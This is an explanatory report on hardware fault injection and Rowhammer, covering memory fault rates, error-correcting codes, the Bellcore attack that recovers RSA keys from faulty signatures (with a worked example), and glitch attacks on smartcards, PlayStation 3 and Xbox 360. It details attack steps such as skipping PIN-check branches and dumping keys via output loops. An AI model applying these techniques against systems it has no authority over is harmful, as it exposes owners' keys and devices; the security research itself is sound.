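# Fault injection and Rowhammer: how reliability faults became security exploits, and whether AI failures could follow

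## What is a hardware fault, and when is it a security problem?

Fault injection means deliberately making a chip or computer malfunction to gain something, such as a secret key, a skipped password check or control of the operating system. Rowhammer is one form of it, in which a program reads the same rows of memory so many times in quick succession that bits in neighbouring rows change value. Both exploit kinds of malfunction that engineers had known about for decades and had treated as a matter of reliability, meaning how often equipment fails and with what consequences. Their history bears on whether some AI failures that developers now put down to noise, quirks or "hallucination" (fluent but false output) could become tools for attackers in the same way.

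### Bits, memory and processors

A computer stores everything as bits, each either 0 or 1. Its main memory is DRAM (dynamic random-access memory), which stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The capacitors sit in rows and columns. To read any of them, the chip must activate the whole row and copy it into a buffer (Lin, Yan and colleagues, *GPUBreach*, 2026). The charge leaks, so the memory must refresh, or rewrite, every row at short intervals, every 64 milliseconds in many chips. Processors also contain a faster kind of memory, SRAM, for copies of the data in current use.

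The processor fetches instructions from memory and carries them out one after another. An instruction might add two numbers, compare two values, or jump elsewhere in the program if the compared values differ. A fault is any deviation from correct operation, such as a stored bit that changes from 1 to 0 or an instruction that the processor skips.

Reliability engineers often define "fault" more strictly. In *Memory Errors in Modern Systems*, Sridharan, DeBardeleben and colleagues (2015) use "fault" for the underlying cause, such as a memory cell stuck at 1, and "error" for the wrong value that results. A fault can exist without causing an error, since a cell stuck at 1 does no harm as long as the program stores a 1 there. Writers on attacks mostly ignore the distinction, but it matters a good deal when people count faults or errors.

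### What causes faults in nature

Radiation is the best-known cause. In early memory chips, impurities in the packaging gave off alpha particles. Manufacturers mostly fixed this by controlling their materials, and *Using Memory Errors to Attack a Virtual Machine* (Govindavajhala and Appel, 2003) identifies cosmic rays, high-energy particles from outer space, as the most likely remaining source. Sridharan and colleagues compared two supercomputers with nearly identical memory from the same three vendors, one close to sea level in Oakland and the other at 7,320 feet in Los Alamos, where the neutron flux is about six times as high. In one vendor's chips, faults that came and went were 2.92 times as frequent at Los Alamos. The ratio was 1.71 for the second vendor and 0.88, or no increase, for the third. So particles still flip bits in DRAM, but how many they flip depends on the vendor, and something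 else must be causing faults as well.

In a recent case from aviation, Airbus (2025) announced on 28 November 2025 that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls of A320-family aircraft, and asked airlines to install protection immediately. This followed an event on a JetBlue flight on 30 October. Europe's aviation regulator, EASA (2026), traced the weakness to a software update to one of the onboard computers. The update had made the aircraft less able to tolerate the same radiation.

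Heat can also cause faults, though it matters less in ordinary use than laboratory work suggests. Govindavajhala and Appel warmed a PC's memory with a 50-watt lamp and began to see isolated, random errors between 80 and 100 °C. *DRAM Errors in the Wild* (Schroeder, Pinheiro and Weber, 2009) followed most of the machines in Google's data centres for two and a half years and found that error rates at least doubled with a rise of 20 °C. But hotter machines were also busier, and the effect of temperature vanished when the researchers compared machines with the same workload.

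Transistors switch more slowly when the supply voltage drops. A processor's clock sets when each result must be ready. If the voltage drops too far or the clock runs too fast, a slow signal arrives too late and the chip records the wrong value. Designers leave a safety margin to prevent this, but a slight defect in a chip may use up most of it.

Such defects are more common than the industry expects. Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*, report that about 5,000 in every million processors and other computing chips in Google's fleet have manufacturing defects that factory tests missed, while the industry expects 100 to 500 at most. Some of these chips work at first and degrade early in life. Around 1,000 per million cause silent data corruption: the program finishes normally, reports no problem and gives a wrong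 answer. These faults are hard to diagnose because a bad chip does not fail on every run, since its voltage, temperature and internal state differ between runs. Of the suspect chips that Google sent back for analysis, the makers could not reproduce any fault in 36%.

A defect in a processor can flip several bits at once. In *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026) simulated wires stuck at 0 or 1 in the logic of a data-centre graphics processor (GPU), a chip that performs many calculations in parallel. Across 63 small test programs, less than 40% of the bit-flip events were single-bit flips.

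### Faults that pass and faults that stay

When a cosmic ray flips a stored bit, the cell is undamaged and the next write corrects the error. Engineers call this a transient fault, or a soft error. A permanent or "hard" fault is damage that makes the cell keep giving wrong values until someone replaces the part. Intermittent faults fall between the two because they recur, but only under some conditions.

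Field data suggest that intermittent and permanent faults are a bigger problem in DRAM than soft errors, which many engineers long considered the main one. In a corrigendum to their study of DDR4 memory (the generation that reached servers in the mid-2010s), Beigi, Cao and colleagues (2024) classify only 39% of one vendor's faults and 28% of another's as likely transient. The rest were intermittent or potentially permanent. In Google's fleet, the worst fifth of the memory modules with errors accounted for over 94% of all errors, a pattern that random particle strikes would not produce.

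When a fault recurs in the same place under the same conditions, a reliability engineer has to replace the part, but an attacker can build an attack around the fault.

### Faults as rates

Reliability engineers describe faults by their frequency. The usual unit is the FIT, for "failures in time": one FIT is one failure per billion hours of device operation. The expected number of faults in a year is then a multiplication:

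faults per year = number of devices × 8,760 hours × FIT ÷ 1,000,000,000

A fleet of 10,000 servers with 288 DRAM chips each, the number in one node of the Los Alamos machine, would have 2.88 million chips and run for about 25.2 billion chip-hours a year. Beigi and colleagues measured 72.08 FIT per chip for one vendor and 96.44 for the other. At those rates, the fleet would average about 1,818 faults a year, or five a day, with the first vendor's memory and about 2,433 a year with the second's.

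At 72.08 FIT per chip, a single chip would run for about 1,580 years on average before a fault, and a single server for about five and a half. If faults strike independently, roughly one server in six has at least one each year. The operator of a fleet therefore needs staff to handle faults, though an individual owner can reasonably ignore them.

Logged errors are a poor measure of how often memory develops faults, because one broken cell can generate thousands of them. Schroeder and colleagues counted logged errors at Google and reported 25,000 to 75,000 FIT per megabit, hundreds of times more than the figures above even before multiplying by the number of megabits on a chip. Sridharan and colleagues found that the Oakland machine logged about four times as many memory errors as the one at Los Alamos, yet had fewer faults, 25 FIT per chip against 40. Their objection to counting errors is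 convincing, but it doesn't affect Google's other finding, that about a third of machines had at least one correctable memory error a year.

The FIT calculation also assumes that nobody chooses where or when a fault occurs, an assumption that fails once there is an attacker.

### Parity, error-correcting codes and redundancy

The simplest safeguard is a parity bit. For each group of bits, the memory stores one extra bit, set so that the total number of 1s is even. If a single bit flips, the total becomes odd and the hardware detects an error. Parity does not identify the flipped bit, so the hardware cannot correct it, and two flips go undetected because they leave the total even.

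An error-correcting code (ECC) uses several parity bits over overlapping groups, so that the pattern of failed checks gives the position of the flipped bit. A small example is the seven-bit Hamming code, which holds parity bits in positions 1, 2 and 4 and data in the other four. The first check covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7; the second covers 2, 3, 6 and 7; the third covers 4, 5, 6 and 7. The data 1011 are stored as 0110011, so that each check covers an even number of 1s. If position 6 flips, the first check still passes but the second and third fail. The parity bits for those two checks are in positions 2 and 4, which add up to 6, so the hardware flips position 6 back.

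Server memory commonly uses a larger, related code with 8 check bits for every 64 bits of data, which requires 12.5% more memory. One of the eight is a parity bit over all the other bits, and it lets the hardware distinguish one flip from two. The code is therefore called SEC-DED, for single-error correction, double-error detection. Three flips make the overall parity odd, just as one flip does, so the hardware may "repair" a bit that was correct and return wrong data with no warning.

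Chipkill, the best-known family of stronger codes, spreads its check bits so that the memory survives the failure of an entire chip. At the rates that Beigi and colleagues give, the fleet of 10,000 servers with the first vendor's memory would have about 433 uncorrectable faults a year under SEC-DED and none under chipkill. SEC-DED can also miss errors entirely, which is worse than detecting them without correcting them. Sridharan and colleagues estimate that a machine the size of the one at Los Alamos, fitted with the least reliable vendor's chips, would suffer an undetected error every 0.8 days if it relied on SEC-DED.

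ECC in memory cannot detect or correct a processor's arithmetic errors. The classic protection against those is redundancy, which means doing the work twice and comparing the results, or doing it three times and taking the majority result. This is justifiable in aircraft and spacecraft, but Mitra and colleagues consider that it takes too much energy, time and chip area for ordinary computers, whose software engineers typically assume that the hardware is always right.

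### What a security engineer asks

Security work begins with a threat model, a statement of what an attacker can do and what must be protected. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) gives one for attacks on NVIDIA GPUs, and it does not include a failure rate. The attacker has no special rights but can run programs on the GPU, which a cloud company may also rent to another customer. The attacker aims to alter that customer's data or to become "root", the user with full control of the machine.

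The threat model implies a set of security boundaries that one party's code or data must not cross without permission. On an ordinary computer, the most important boundary separates application programs from the kernel, the core of the operating system, which decides what memory each program may use. Privilege escalation means gaining rights that one was not given, for instance by getting from an ordinary program into the kernel.

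Software can enforce these boundaries only if the hardware works as specified. For memory, this means that access to one address should have no unintended side effects on data at other addresses, as Mutlu and Kim (2019) state in *RowHammer*. Govindavajhala and Appel point out that every mathematical proof that a program is safe to run assumes that the computer executes its instructions faithfully. A flipped bit makes that assumption false, and the proof then guarantees nothing, even if the software contains no mistake.

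How much a flipped bit matters depends on its position. Suppose an uncompressed photograph records the brightness of one pixel as 11001000, or 200 on a scale from 0 to 255. If the last bit flips, the brightness becomes 201, which is too small a change to see. If the first bit flips, the brightness becomes 72, which leaves one dark pixel among several million.

Now suppose the bit belongs to a file's permissions. Unix-like systems store these in nine bits. The first three control whether the owner can read, write and run the file, the next three do the same for the owner's group, and the last three for everybody else. The setting 110 100 100 lets the owner read and change the file, and everyone else only read it. If the eighth bit flips, the setting becomes 110 100 110, and every user of the machine can change the file. If the file is the list of administrators, any user can add a name to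 it.

The two events are physically the same, and a reliability engineer would count each as one fault. A fault becomes a security problem when it alters something a security boundary depends on, and when someone the boundary should keep out can cause the fault, select it, or wait for it.

### Chronology

- **1996:** Dan Boneh, Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton of the research company Bellcore announce that one faulty RSA signature can reveal the signer's secret key.
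- **2003:** Govindavajhala and Appel use a lamp to cause memory errors that give an untrusted program control of a Java virtual machine, the software meant to confine it.
- **2011:** Artem Dinaburg registers internet names one bit away from popular ones and receives traffic from computers that appear to have suffered memory errors.
- **2011:** Hobbyists run unauthorised software on Microsoft's Xbox 360 by sending very short pulses to the processor's reset line.
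- **2014:** Yoongu Kim and colleagues publish the first detailed study of Rowhammer, with bit flips in 110 of 129 memory modules.
- **2015:** Google's Project Zero team uses Rowhammer to gain kernel privileges from an ordinary program.
- **2017:** The CLKSCREW attack uses a phone's own power-management controls to cause faults in its protected zone.
- **2019:** The Plundervolt attack lowers the voltage of Intel processors from software and recovers keys from their protected memory areas.
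- **2025:** Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, in *GPUHammer*, carry out the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete GPU and damage the accuracy of AI models stored there.
- **2026:** *GPUBreach* extends GPU Rowhammer to control of the whole computer, and *GPUThor* achieves privilege escalation on a GPU with ECC switched on.

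## How can one wrong signature reveal an RSA key?

A flipped bit in a cryptographic calculation can give away a secret key. Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton discovered this in 1996 for RSA, a widely used method of signing data. Bellcore's press release *Now, Smart Cards Can Leak Secrets* (25 September 1996) announced the discovery before anyone had tried the attack on a physical device. Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton (1997) presented the mathematics at the Eurocrypt conference in *On the Importance of Checking Cryptographic Protocols for Faults*.

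### RSA signatures and the CRT shortcut

A digital signature is a number that only the holder of a secret key can compute but anyone can check. The owner of an RSA key picks two large primes, p and q, and publishes their product N along with another number, e. The owner keeps p, q and a further number d secret, where d satisfies the condition that e × d leaves remainder 1 on division by (p − 1) × (q − 1). To sign a message, written as a number m, the owner computes

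s = m^d mod N

where "mod N" means the remainder after division by N. Anyone can check the signature by computing s^e mod N, which gives back m if s is correct.

Anyone who factors N into p and q can compute d and forge signatures, so RSA is secure only if factoring N is hard. In 1996, the best factoring method had factored numbers of up to 431 bits, and products commonly used 512-bit keys. Typical keys now have 2,048 bits.

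Raising m to the power d is slow because d is about as long as N. Most implementations therefore use a shortcut based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem (CRT), a result in number theory that lets the signer work modulo p and modulo q separately and combine the results:

a = m^d mod p

b = m^d mod q

s = b + q × (c × (a − b) mod p)

Here c is a stored constant for which c × q leaves remainder 1 when divided by p. When working modulo p, the signer can replace d with d mod (p − 1), which is half as long. The calculations modulo p and modulo q each need half as many multiplications as the original, and each multiplication takes about a quarter of the time because the numbers are half as long. Each calculation takes about an eighth of the original time, so the two together take about a quarter.

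### The attack

Suppose a fault changes b to a wrong value b′ while a stays correct. The device combines a and b′ into a wrong signature, s′. Both s and s′ leave the remainder a on division by p, so their difference is a multiple of p. They leave different remainders on division by q, so the difference is not a multiple of q. Since N = p × q,

gcd(s − s′, N) = p

where gcd is the greatest common divisor. Euclid's algorithm, a short series of divisions with remainder, finds it almost at once even for numbers hundreds of digits long. If the fault hits a instead of b, the result is q.

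The attack works as long as a is right, no matter how many bits of b change or what changed them. A longer key doesn't help, because the attacker never has to factor N by brute force. Joye, Lenstra and Quisquater add in *Chinese Remaindering Based Cryptosystems in the Presence of Faults* that a permanent defect, such as a damaged wire, can expose the key just as a passing error can.

This version needs a correct and a faulty signature on the same message. Lenstra (1996), in *Memo on RSA signature generation in the presence of faults*, removed the need for the correct one. The memo bears the date 28 September, three days after Bellcore's announcement. Lenstra's idea was to run the public check on the faulty signature. Modulo p, s′ equals the correct signature, so (s′)^e leaves the same remainder as m. Modulo q it does not. Therefore

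gcd((s′)^e − m, N) = p

and an attacker who knows the message needs only one wrong signature.

### An example with small numbers

In this example, p = 11 and q = 17, so N = 187. The public exponent is e = 3. The private exponent is d = 107, because 3 × 107 = 321, which leaves remainder 1 when divided by 10 × 16 = 160. The message is m = 5.

The two halves are a = 5^107 mod 11 = 3 and b = 5^107 mod 17 = 11. The constant c is 2, because 2 × 17 = 34 leaves remainder 1 when divided by 11. Combining the halves gives the signature s = 11 + 17 × (2 × (3 − 11) mod 11) = 11 + 17 × 6 = 113. It passes the check, since 113^3 mod 187 = 5.

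Suppose a fault flips the last bit of b, changing it from 1011 (11) to 1010 (10). The device then computes s′ = 10 + 17 × (2 × (3 − 10) mod 11) = 10 + 17 × 8 = 146. An attacker who has both signatures can compute gcd(113 − 146, 187) = gcd(33, 187) = 11, which is p.

With the faulty signature alone, the attacker computes 146^3 mod 187 = 82 and subtracts the message to get 77. Euclid's algorithm then takes three divisions: 187 = 2 × 77 + 33, 77 = 2 × 33 + 11, and 33 = 3 × 11. The last divisor is 11, so p = 11 and q = 187 ÷ 11 = 17. The attacker uses p and q to compute d = 107 and can then sign anything in the owner's name.

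### Why padding matters

Lenstra's version works only if the attacker knows m exactly. In real systems, m is a hash of the message, which is a short fingerprint, padded to the length of N.

The older padding standard, PKCS#1 v1.5, puts fixed bytes in front of the hash. Anyone who knows the message can rebuild m, and signing it twice gives the same m, so both versions of the attack work. A newer scheme, PSS, mixes in a random value, or salt. The verifier recovers the salt from the signature, which is impossible if the signature is wrong, so an attacker with a faulty signature doesn't know m. The random value protects the key only if it stays hidden. Zapalowicz (2012) notes that the attack still works on schemes that send the random value along with the signature.

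### Other schemes that leak

*On the Importance of Eliminating Errors in Cryptographic Computations* (Boneh, DeMillo and Lipton, 2001), the full version of the Bellcore work, extends the idea to RSA without the shortcut and to two identification schemes, in which a device proves that it holds a secret without revealing it. These attacks assume a more specific fault, in which a single bit flips in a stored intermediate value.

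Without CRT, devices commonly compute m^d by going through the bits of d from lowest to highest, multiplying a running product by a power of m whenever the bit is 1. If bit i of the running product flips partway through, the final signature is off by 2^i × m^w, where w consists of the bits of d not yet processed. The attacker collects many faulty signatures and starts with those where the fault came late, since w then contains only a few unknown bits. For each guess at those bits, the attacker corrects the signature accordingly and checks it with the public key. A correct guess passes, and the attacker moves on to the next few bits. A 1,024-bit key requires about 1,000 faulty signatures.

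In the Fiat–Shamir identification scheme, the device picks a random number r and sends r² mod N. The verifier then names some of the device's secret numbers, and the device replies with r × P, where P is their product. The verifier knows P² from public data and can check the reply, but r hides P. If a bit of r flips while the device waits, it replies with (r + E) × P, where E is plus or minus a power of two. A dishonest verifier squares the reply and divides by P² to get (r + E)². Subtracting r² leaves 2Er + E², so the verifier can try each possible E, solve for r and then find P. With ten secrets, a typical number, about ten faulty runs reveal them all. The verifier doesn't need to time the fault precisely, because it can come at any point during the wait.

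The Schnorr scheme is harder to break. Its reply is the sum of a random r and a multiple of the secret, and each faulty run reveals only one bit of r. The attacker needs enough runs to cover every bit position, and Boneh and colleagues estimate that this takes about 10,000 runs. Their estimate seems to assume numbers of about 1,024 bits. For the 160-bit numbers they describe as typical of Schnorr, their formula gives about 1,030 runs.

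Bellcore said in its announcement that the new method did not work on secret-key ciphers such as DES, then the standard for encrypting data. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir soon found a method that worked on them. Their "differential fault analysis" compares correct and faulty encryptions of the same data to work out the key. Boneh and colleagues report that some of its techniques can recover the key even when the attacker does not know the cipher's design.

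### Checking the signature before releasing it

The simplest remedy is for the device to check its own signature before releasing it. It computes s^e mod N and releases the signature only if the result equals m. This is fast when e is small. With e = 65,537, the usual choice on the web, the check takes 17 multiplications, compared with well over a thousand for the signature. But e can be as long as d, in which case checking roughly doubles the running time.

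Bellcore suggested doing the calculation twice and comparing the answers, but conceded that some applications could not accept the delay. Repeating the calculation also may not catch a permanent defect, which could give the same wrong answer both times.

Rauzy and Guilley (2014), in *A Formal Proof of Countermeasures Against Fault Injection Attacks on CRT-RSA*, list two further objections to the public check. Some devices store only the values that the CRT shortcut needs, which do not include e. An attacker may also inject a fault into the comparison itself.

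Checking the output doesn't protect Fiat–Shamir, because the device correctly computes the reply for the r in its memory, even if a fault has changed that r. The remedy is to protect r with error-detecting bits, which reliability engineers also use to protect memory.

### Why cheaper countermeasures failed

Smartcard designers wanted something faster than the full check. Shamir proposed picking a small random number r, computing the two halves modulo p × r and q × r, and comparing them modulo r. Both halves are the same power of m, so they match modulo r unless there was a fault. If they match, the device reduces them modulo p and q and combines them as usual. A random error in either half has about a 1 in r chance of going undetected, or one in several billion for a 32-bit r.

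The weakness is that nothing checks the later steps. Boneh and colleagues had already warned that errors in the combination step needed a separate defence. To find every such gap, Rauzy and Guilley wrote a program that treats the signing procedure as a formula. It replaces one intermediate value at a time with zero or a random number, simplifies the formula, and tests whether the output is wrong modulo exactly one of the primes, which would make the gcd attack work.

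| Version of RSA-CRT | Possible single faults | Reveal the key if the value becomes random | Reveal the key if the value becomes zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 12 | 8 | 9 |
| Shamir | 31 | 10 | 9 |
| Aumüller and colleagues | 52 | 0 | 0 |

Shamir's method leaves about as many harmful faults as no protection, though they are harder to produce. On an unprotected device, the attacker can strike at any time during a long exponentiation. With Shamir's check, some of the remaining targets are single subtractions, and hitting one requires good timing. Rauzy and Guilley consider such timing well within reach of existing equipment.

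The version by Christian Aumüller and colleagues also checks the combination step and withstands any single fault in the model. Two faults can defeat it if one of them disables a check by setting its result to zero.

David Vigilant published another method in 2008. It gives the message a known remainder, 1 + r, modulo r². Raising 1 + r to the power d gives 1 + d × r modulo r², so the device can predict the remainder of a correct result without a second exponentiation. Two years later, Jean-Sébastien Coron and colleagues reported three weaknesses in the method and published repairs. In *Formal Analysis of CRT-RSA Vigilant's Countermeasure Against the BellCoRe Attack*, Rauzy and Guilley (2014) found that only one of the three was real. In that case, if a fault changed p or q while the device computed N, the wrong N appeared on both sides of the final check and cancelled out. The other two came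 from a speed optimisation that Vigilant's original did not contain. Rauzy and Guilley also found that two of the nine checks were unnecessary.

Rauzy and Guilley blame the way engineers developed these methods, adding a check for each attack they knew of. This approach doesn't guarantee that the checks cover everything or that each one is needed. Rauzy and Guilley's own proofs cover corrupted data, but not a fault that makes the processor skip an instruction, such as the one that performs the check.

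An attacker who can control the fault closely enough can get around even the full public check. In *Revisiting PACD-based Attacks on RSA-CRT*, Barbu, Grémy and Lescuyer study a fault that forces the leading bits of one half to zero. With seven such bits in each of 2,500 signatures, they recovered a 1,024-bit key in 63% of trials. An earlier attack of this type needed 32 bits. The reduction matters because about one correct value in 128 begins with seven zeros anyway. The fault then changes nothing, so the signature passes the check, and the attacker learns that those seven bits are zero. Collecting 2,500 such signatures would take roughly 320,000 attempts. This is a realistic threat to a smartcard in the attacker's hands, but natural errors would hardly ever produce such a pattern.

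### Keys recovered from errors that nobody caused

In 1996 it was unclear whether these attacks mattered outside smartcards, which an attacker can hold and disturb. Lipton argued in the press release that "even servers are not safe", because every computer makes mistakes from time to time. Bellcore did not estimate how often. It wrote in a note issued with the paper, "The likelihood of faults occurring is not discussed in the paper" (quoted in Young's 1996 mailing list post, *On the Importance of Checking Computations*). Joye and colleagues expected minimal practical impact, since many devices already had at least one suitable defence.

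In *Open to a fault*, Sullivan, Sippe and colleagues (2022) tested Lipton's claim on real traffic that used TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. When a browser connects using TLS 1.2 or earlier, the server usually signs a set of values that includes random numbers from both sides. These values all cross the network unencrypted, so an eavesdropper can compute m and apply Lenstra's formula to any signature that fails.

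From October 2021 to May 2022, the researchers recorded the opening messages of connections on two university networks, in San Diego and Boulder, Colorado. They logged 5.8 billion connections and 2.7 billion server signatures. Nearly 2,000 of the signatures were invalid, and 1,648 of those used the older PKCS#1 v1.5 padding.

Most of these did not reveal a key. In 1,442 cases, the padding was intact and only the hash was wrong, so the RSA calculation itself was correct. Another six had corrupted labels. The researchers computed the gcd for the remaining 200, and 11 of them gave a factor of N. That is about one such error per 245 million signatures.

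Those 11 signatures exposed three private keys, all belonging to the Chinese internet company Baidu. The same keys protected 1.2 million of the recorded connections, to 1,121 different server addresses. Baidu said its servers used a hardware accelerator for signing. Nine of the 11 errors involved the same key and occurred in the same half of the calculation, so the researchers suspect a single failing component. That would be more like the intermittent defects Google finds in its processors than a random particle strike. Baidu added a software check and replaced its keys in February 2022.

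The researchers also connected to servers across the internet themselves and searched older scans for invalid signatures. They recovered another 127 keys this way, 73 of them from three weeks of daily scans in 2022. Nearly all the 2022 keys they could trace came from Cisco products for remote access to company networks. Nine belonged to wildcard certificates, which are valid for every site under an organisation's domain name, so a fault in one remote-access device could let an attacker impersonate the organisation's other servers.

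These keys leaked because the software that signed with them still lacked the 1996 remedy of checking each signature. Joye and colleagues were right that a careful implementation is safe, but they overestimated how common such implementations were. In 2015, when Florian Weimer of the software company Red Hat found more than 200 keys by a similar scan, almost no TLS software checked its signatures. Of the eight open-source libraries that Sullivan and colleagues examined, OpenSSL had added a check in 2001 and the other seven did so between 2015 and 2019. Some commercial products still had no check in 2022.

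TLS 1.3, the current version, encrypts the server's signature and requires PSS padding, so an eavesdropper can't recover the key this way. But many servers still accept TLS 1.2 with the same key, and a faulty signature in a TLS 1.2 connection would compromise that key for both versions.

Eavesdroppers can also attack SSH, the protocol that administrators use to control servers remotely. SSH signatures cover a secret that an eavesdropper cannot see, and researchers had believed that this prevented an eavesdropper from working out m. *Passive SSH key compromise via lattices* showed that a more advanced method can still recover the key with commonly used signature settings, and reported hundreds of exposed keys.

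An eavesdropper who uses these methods leaves no trace on the server or the client, so server logs cannot show whether anyone has used them. According to a leaked Canadian intelligence document that Sullivan and colleagues cite, more than 95% of TLS connections in 2011 used the server's RSA key to protect the session itself. Anyone who had recorded that traffic and later obtained the key could read it. Sullivan and colleagues ask whether an intelligence agency exploited such errors before 2015, but they have no evidence that one did.

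## How were smartcards and game consoles broken with voltage and clock glitches?

Someone who holds a chip can cause it to make mistakes, while an eavesdropper on web traffic has to wait for them. A smartcard, such as a bank card or a pay-TV card, takes its power and clock signal from the reader, so whoever controls the reader controls both. A glitch is a very short disturbance of the power, the clock signal, or the reset line that restarts a processor. Pay-TV pirates were using glitches to read keys out of smartcards before Bellcore announced its attack on RSA, and hobbyists later used them to take over game consoles.

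### Why a short pulse corrupts an instruction

A processor works in steps, one for each tick of its clock. During a step, signals travel through chains of transistors that compute the processor's next state. At the tick, circuits called flip-flops sample these signals and store one bit each. Every transistor and wire adds a small delay, so the slowest path sets the highest clock speed at which the chip works correctly (Anderson and Kuhn, 1996, *Tamper Resistance*).

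Suppose the clock ticks every 200 nanoseconds and the slowest signal needs 120 to settle. If one tick comes after 50 nanoseconds, the flip-flops on fast paths store the right values, while those on slow paths store old or half-finished ones. If the wrong bits belong to an instruction, the processor executes a different instruction. The next tick comes on time, and the program continues from there.

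A dip in the supply voltage can do the same without any change to the clock, because it slows the signals. It also shifts the level at which a circuit distinguishes a 1 from a 0.

The attacker can't predict which glitch will cause which wrong instruction. But a chip behaves quite consistently at a given voltage and temperature, so the attacker can restart it, send it the same inputs at the same times, and vary the glitch until it has a useful effect. Anderson and Kuhn describe this search as fairly simple.

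### What one skipped instruction can do

The attack on RSA in the previous section needs an error in arithmetic. Glitchers more often aim at a branch, an instruction that decides which part of the program runs next. A simple PIN check might look like this:

```
1  compare the entered PIN with the stored PIN
2  if they differ, go to 5
3  unlock the card
4  stop
5  count a failed attempt
6  stop
```

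If a glitch turns line 2 into a harmless instruction, the processor goes on to line 3 and unlocks the card, whatever PIN the attacker entered. The attacker gets in without learning anything about the PIN. Encryption elsewhere on the card doesn't help, because the program now runs as if the correct PIN had been entered.

Another good target is the loop that sends an answer from the card to the reader. Anderson and Kuhn give an example much like this one:

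```
1  b = address of the answer
2  a = length of the answer
3  if a = 0, go to 8
4  send the byte stored at address b
5  b = b + 1
6  a = a - 1
7  go to 3
8  continue with the program
```

Normally the loop stops when the counter a reaches zero. If a glitch disables the branch in line 3 at that moment, the card sends one extra byte, and line 6 then subtracts 1 from zero. In an 8-bit counter, the result wraps round to 255, so the loop sends another 255 bytes. A single fault therefore releases the 256 bytes that follow the answer in memory. An attacker who repeats the glitch can read out the rest of the memory, which may include the card's keys.

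Glitches can also end a loop early. *Design Principles for Tamper-Resistant Smartcard Processors* (Kömmerling and Kuhn, 1999) mentions ciphers that scramble data in a loop of many rounds. If a glitch ends the loop after one round, the encryption is easy to break.

### Pay-TV pirates

Pay-TV gave attackers a reason to break smartcards and as many cards as they wanted. Broadcasters encrypted their channels, and each subscriber's card held the secrets needed to decrypt them. Pirates who extracted those secrets could sell clone cards. According to Kömmerling and Kuhn, from about 1994 pirates reverse engineered almost every type of smartcard processor used for pay-TV in Europe, and later in America and Asia. The industry had to replace its processors several times.

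Some early attacks needed only sticky tape. Anderson and Kuhn describe pay-TV cards that started with every channel enabled. The broadcaster then sent signals to switch off the channels that the subscriber had not paid for. To record this change, the card needed a higher voltage, which it received through a separate contact. Subscribers covered that contact with tape, cancelled their subscriptions and kept watching.

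Glitching also came from pay-TV hackers. In *Improved DFA*, a note of November 1996, Anderson and Kuhn disclaim credit for the idea and report that these hackers had known of it for at least a year, which means since autumn 1995 at the latest, most of a year before Bellcore's announcement. The hackers used glitches to make a card's output loops run past their intended end and dump keys. The date rests on Anderson and Kuhn's word, but researchers rarely give away credit without reason. They also pointed out that making a card execute instructions incorrectly was already a proven attack, while nobody had yet demonstrated the random single-bit errors that the academic papers assumed.

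A glitch attack took skill to design but little to use. Pirates often dissolved a card's packaging in acid and probed the chip under a microscope to learn how its hardware and software worked, then used that knowledge to design the attack. Kömmerling and Kuhn found that a finished attack usually worked within seconds on any card with the same processor type and software version. It left the card undamaged, and the equipment could pass for an ordinary card reader.

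Broadcasters also retaliated by sending messages over the air that altered a pirated card's memory so that its program entered an endless loop at startup. The card then stopped answering commands, and its owner could not repair it in the usual way. Dealers sold devices called "unloopers", which glitched the processor out of the loop so that the owner could rewrite the card.

The broadcasters had put the pirates' cards into an endless loop, which is an unusually easy target. The processor returns to the same branch every few ticks, so a glitch that misses once may hit on the next pass. The hacking group fail0verflow later applied the principle to a control chip in Sony's PlayStation 4. Its *PS4 Aux Hax 2* reviews the chip's code for good places to glitch and names the infinite loop as the most attractive pattern.

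### The PlayStation 3's memory map

Like a broadcaster, a console maker has to protect the device from its owner. Sony's PlayStation 3 did this with a hypervisor, a small program with more privileges than the operating system. Sony let owners run Linux on the console, but the hypervisor blocked Linux from accessing the graphics processor and other parts of the hardware (Lawson, 2010, *How the Playstation 3 Hypervisor Was Hacked*).

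In January 2010 George Hotz, already known for hacking the iPhone, released an attack that began in Linux and ended with control of all the console's memory. It went after the memory map, the table in which the hypervisor records which memory each program may use. *Hacking embedded systems* (2010) gives a summary of the method, which had four steps:

1. Hotz's program asked the hypervisor for a block of memory and filled part of the map with duplicate entries pointing to it.
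2. The program gave the block back, and the hypervisor started to delete the entries. Meanwhile, Hotz pressed a button that sent a pulse to the memory bus, the wires between the processor and its memory. If the pulse spoiled a deletion, Linux kept an entry for memory that no longer belonged to it.
3. The program asked for new areas of virtual memory until the hypervisor put one of its own tables in the block that Linux could still change.
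4. The program edited that table to give itself access to the rest of memory.

The hypervisor's records were correct only if every write to memory succeeded, but the hypervisor did not confirm that the deletions had worked. Hotz therefore did not need to defeat a password or signature check.

The attack was unreliable. Darknet's *Playstation 3 (PS3) Finally Hacked & Exploit Released* (2010) quotes Hotz's instructions, in which he told users to "try this multiple times" and warned that Linux or the hypervisor would sometimes crash instead. He gave no success rate. Lawson thought the timing did not have to be exact, since an attacker could repeat the pulse until it worked.

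Controlling the hypervisor was not enough to play pirated games. A pirate still had to capture each disc's unique key, which the disc drive passed to the hypervisor, and remove any protection inside the game. But Hotz could now copy the hypervisor and study it. In Threatpost's *Inside the PlayStation 3 Exploit*, Lawson predicts that somebody will probably find a software bug in the copy and that ordinary users will get an attack based on it, which would not require a glitch.

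Sony never fixed the original vulnerability. The PS3 Developer wiki's *Vulnerabilities* page lists the glitch as impossible to patch because the weakness is in the hardware, and credits a hacker called Kafuu with making it work again in 2025 on a later PS3 model with recent system software.

### The Xbox 360's hash comparison

Microsoft's Xbox 360 starts up in stages. Each stage loads the next, computes its hash and compares that hash with a stored value. If the two differ, the console stops. The comparison function goes through both values and reports whether it found a difference.

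A hobbyist, GliGli, made that function report "no differences" for a program that Microsoft had not approved. A normal signal on the processor's reset line restarts the whole chip. If the signal is short enough, the processor keeps running but may carry out some instructions wrongly, as PT SWARM's *Xbox 360 security in details* describes. GliGli and a colleague slowed the processor down, waited for the comparison to begin, and sent a tiny reset pulse partway through it. They found the right moment by trying random timings, noting which worked, and narrowing the range. Success rates formed a bell-shaped curve around the best timing.

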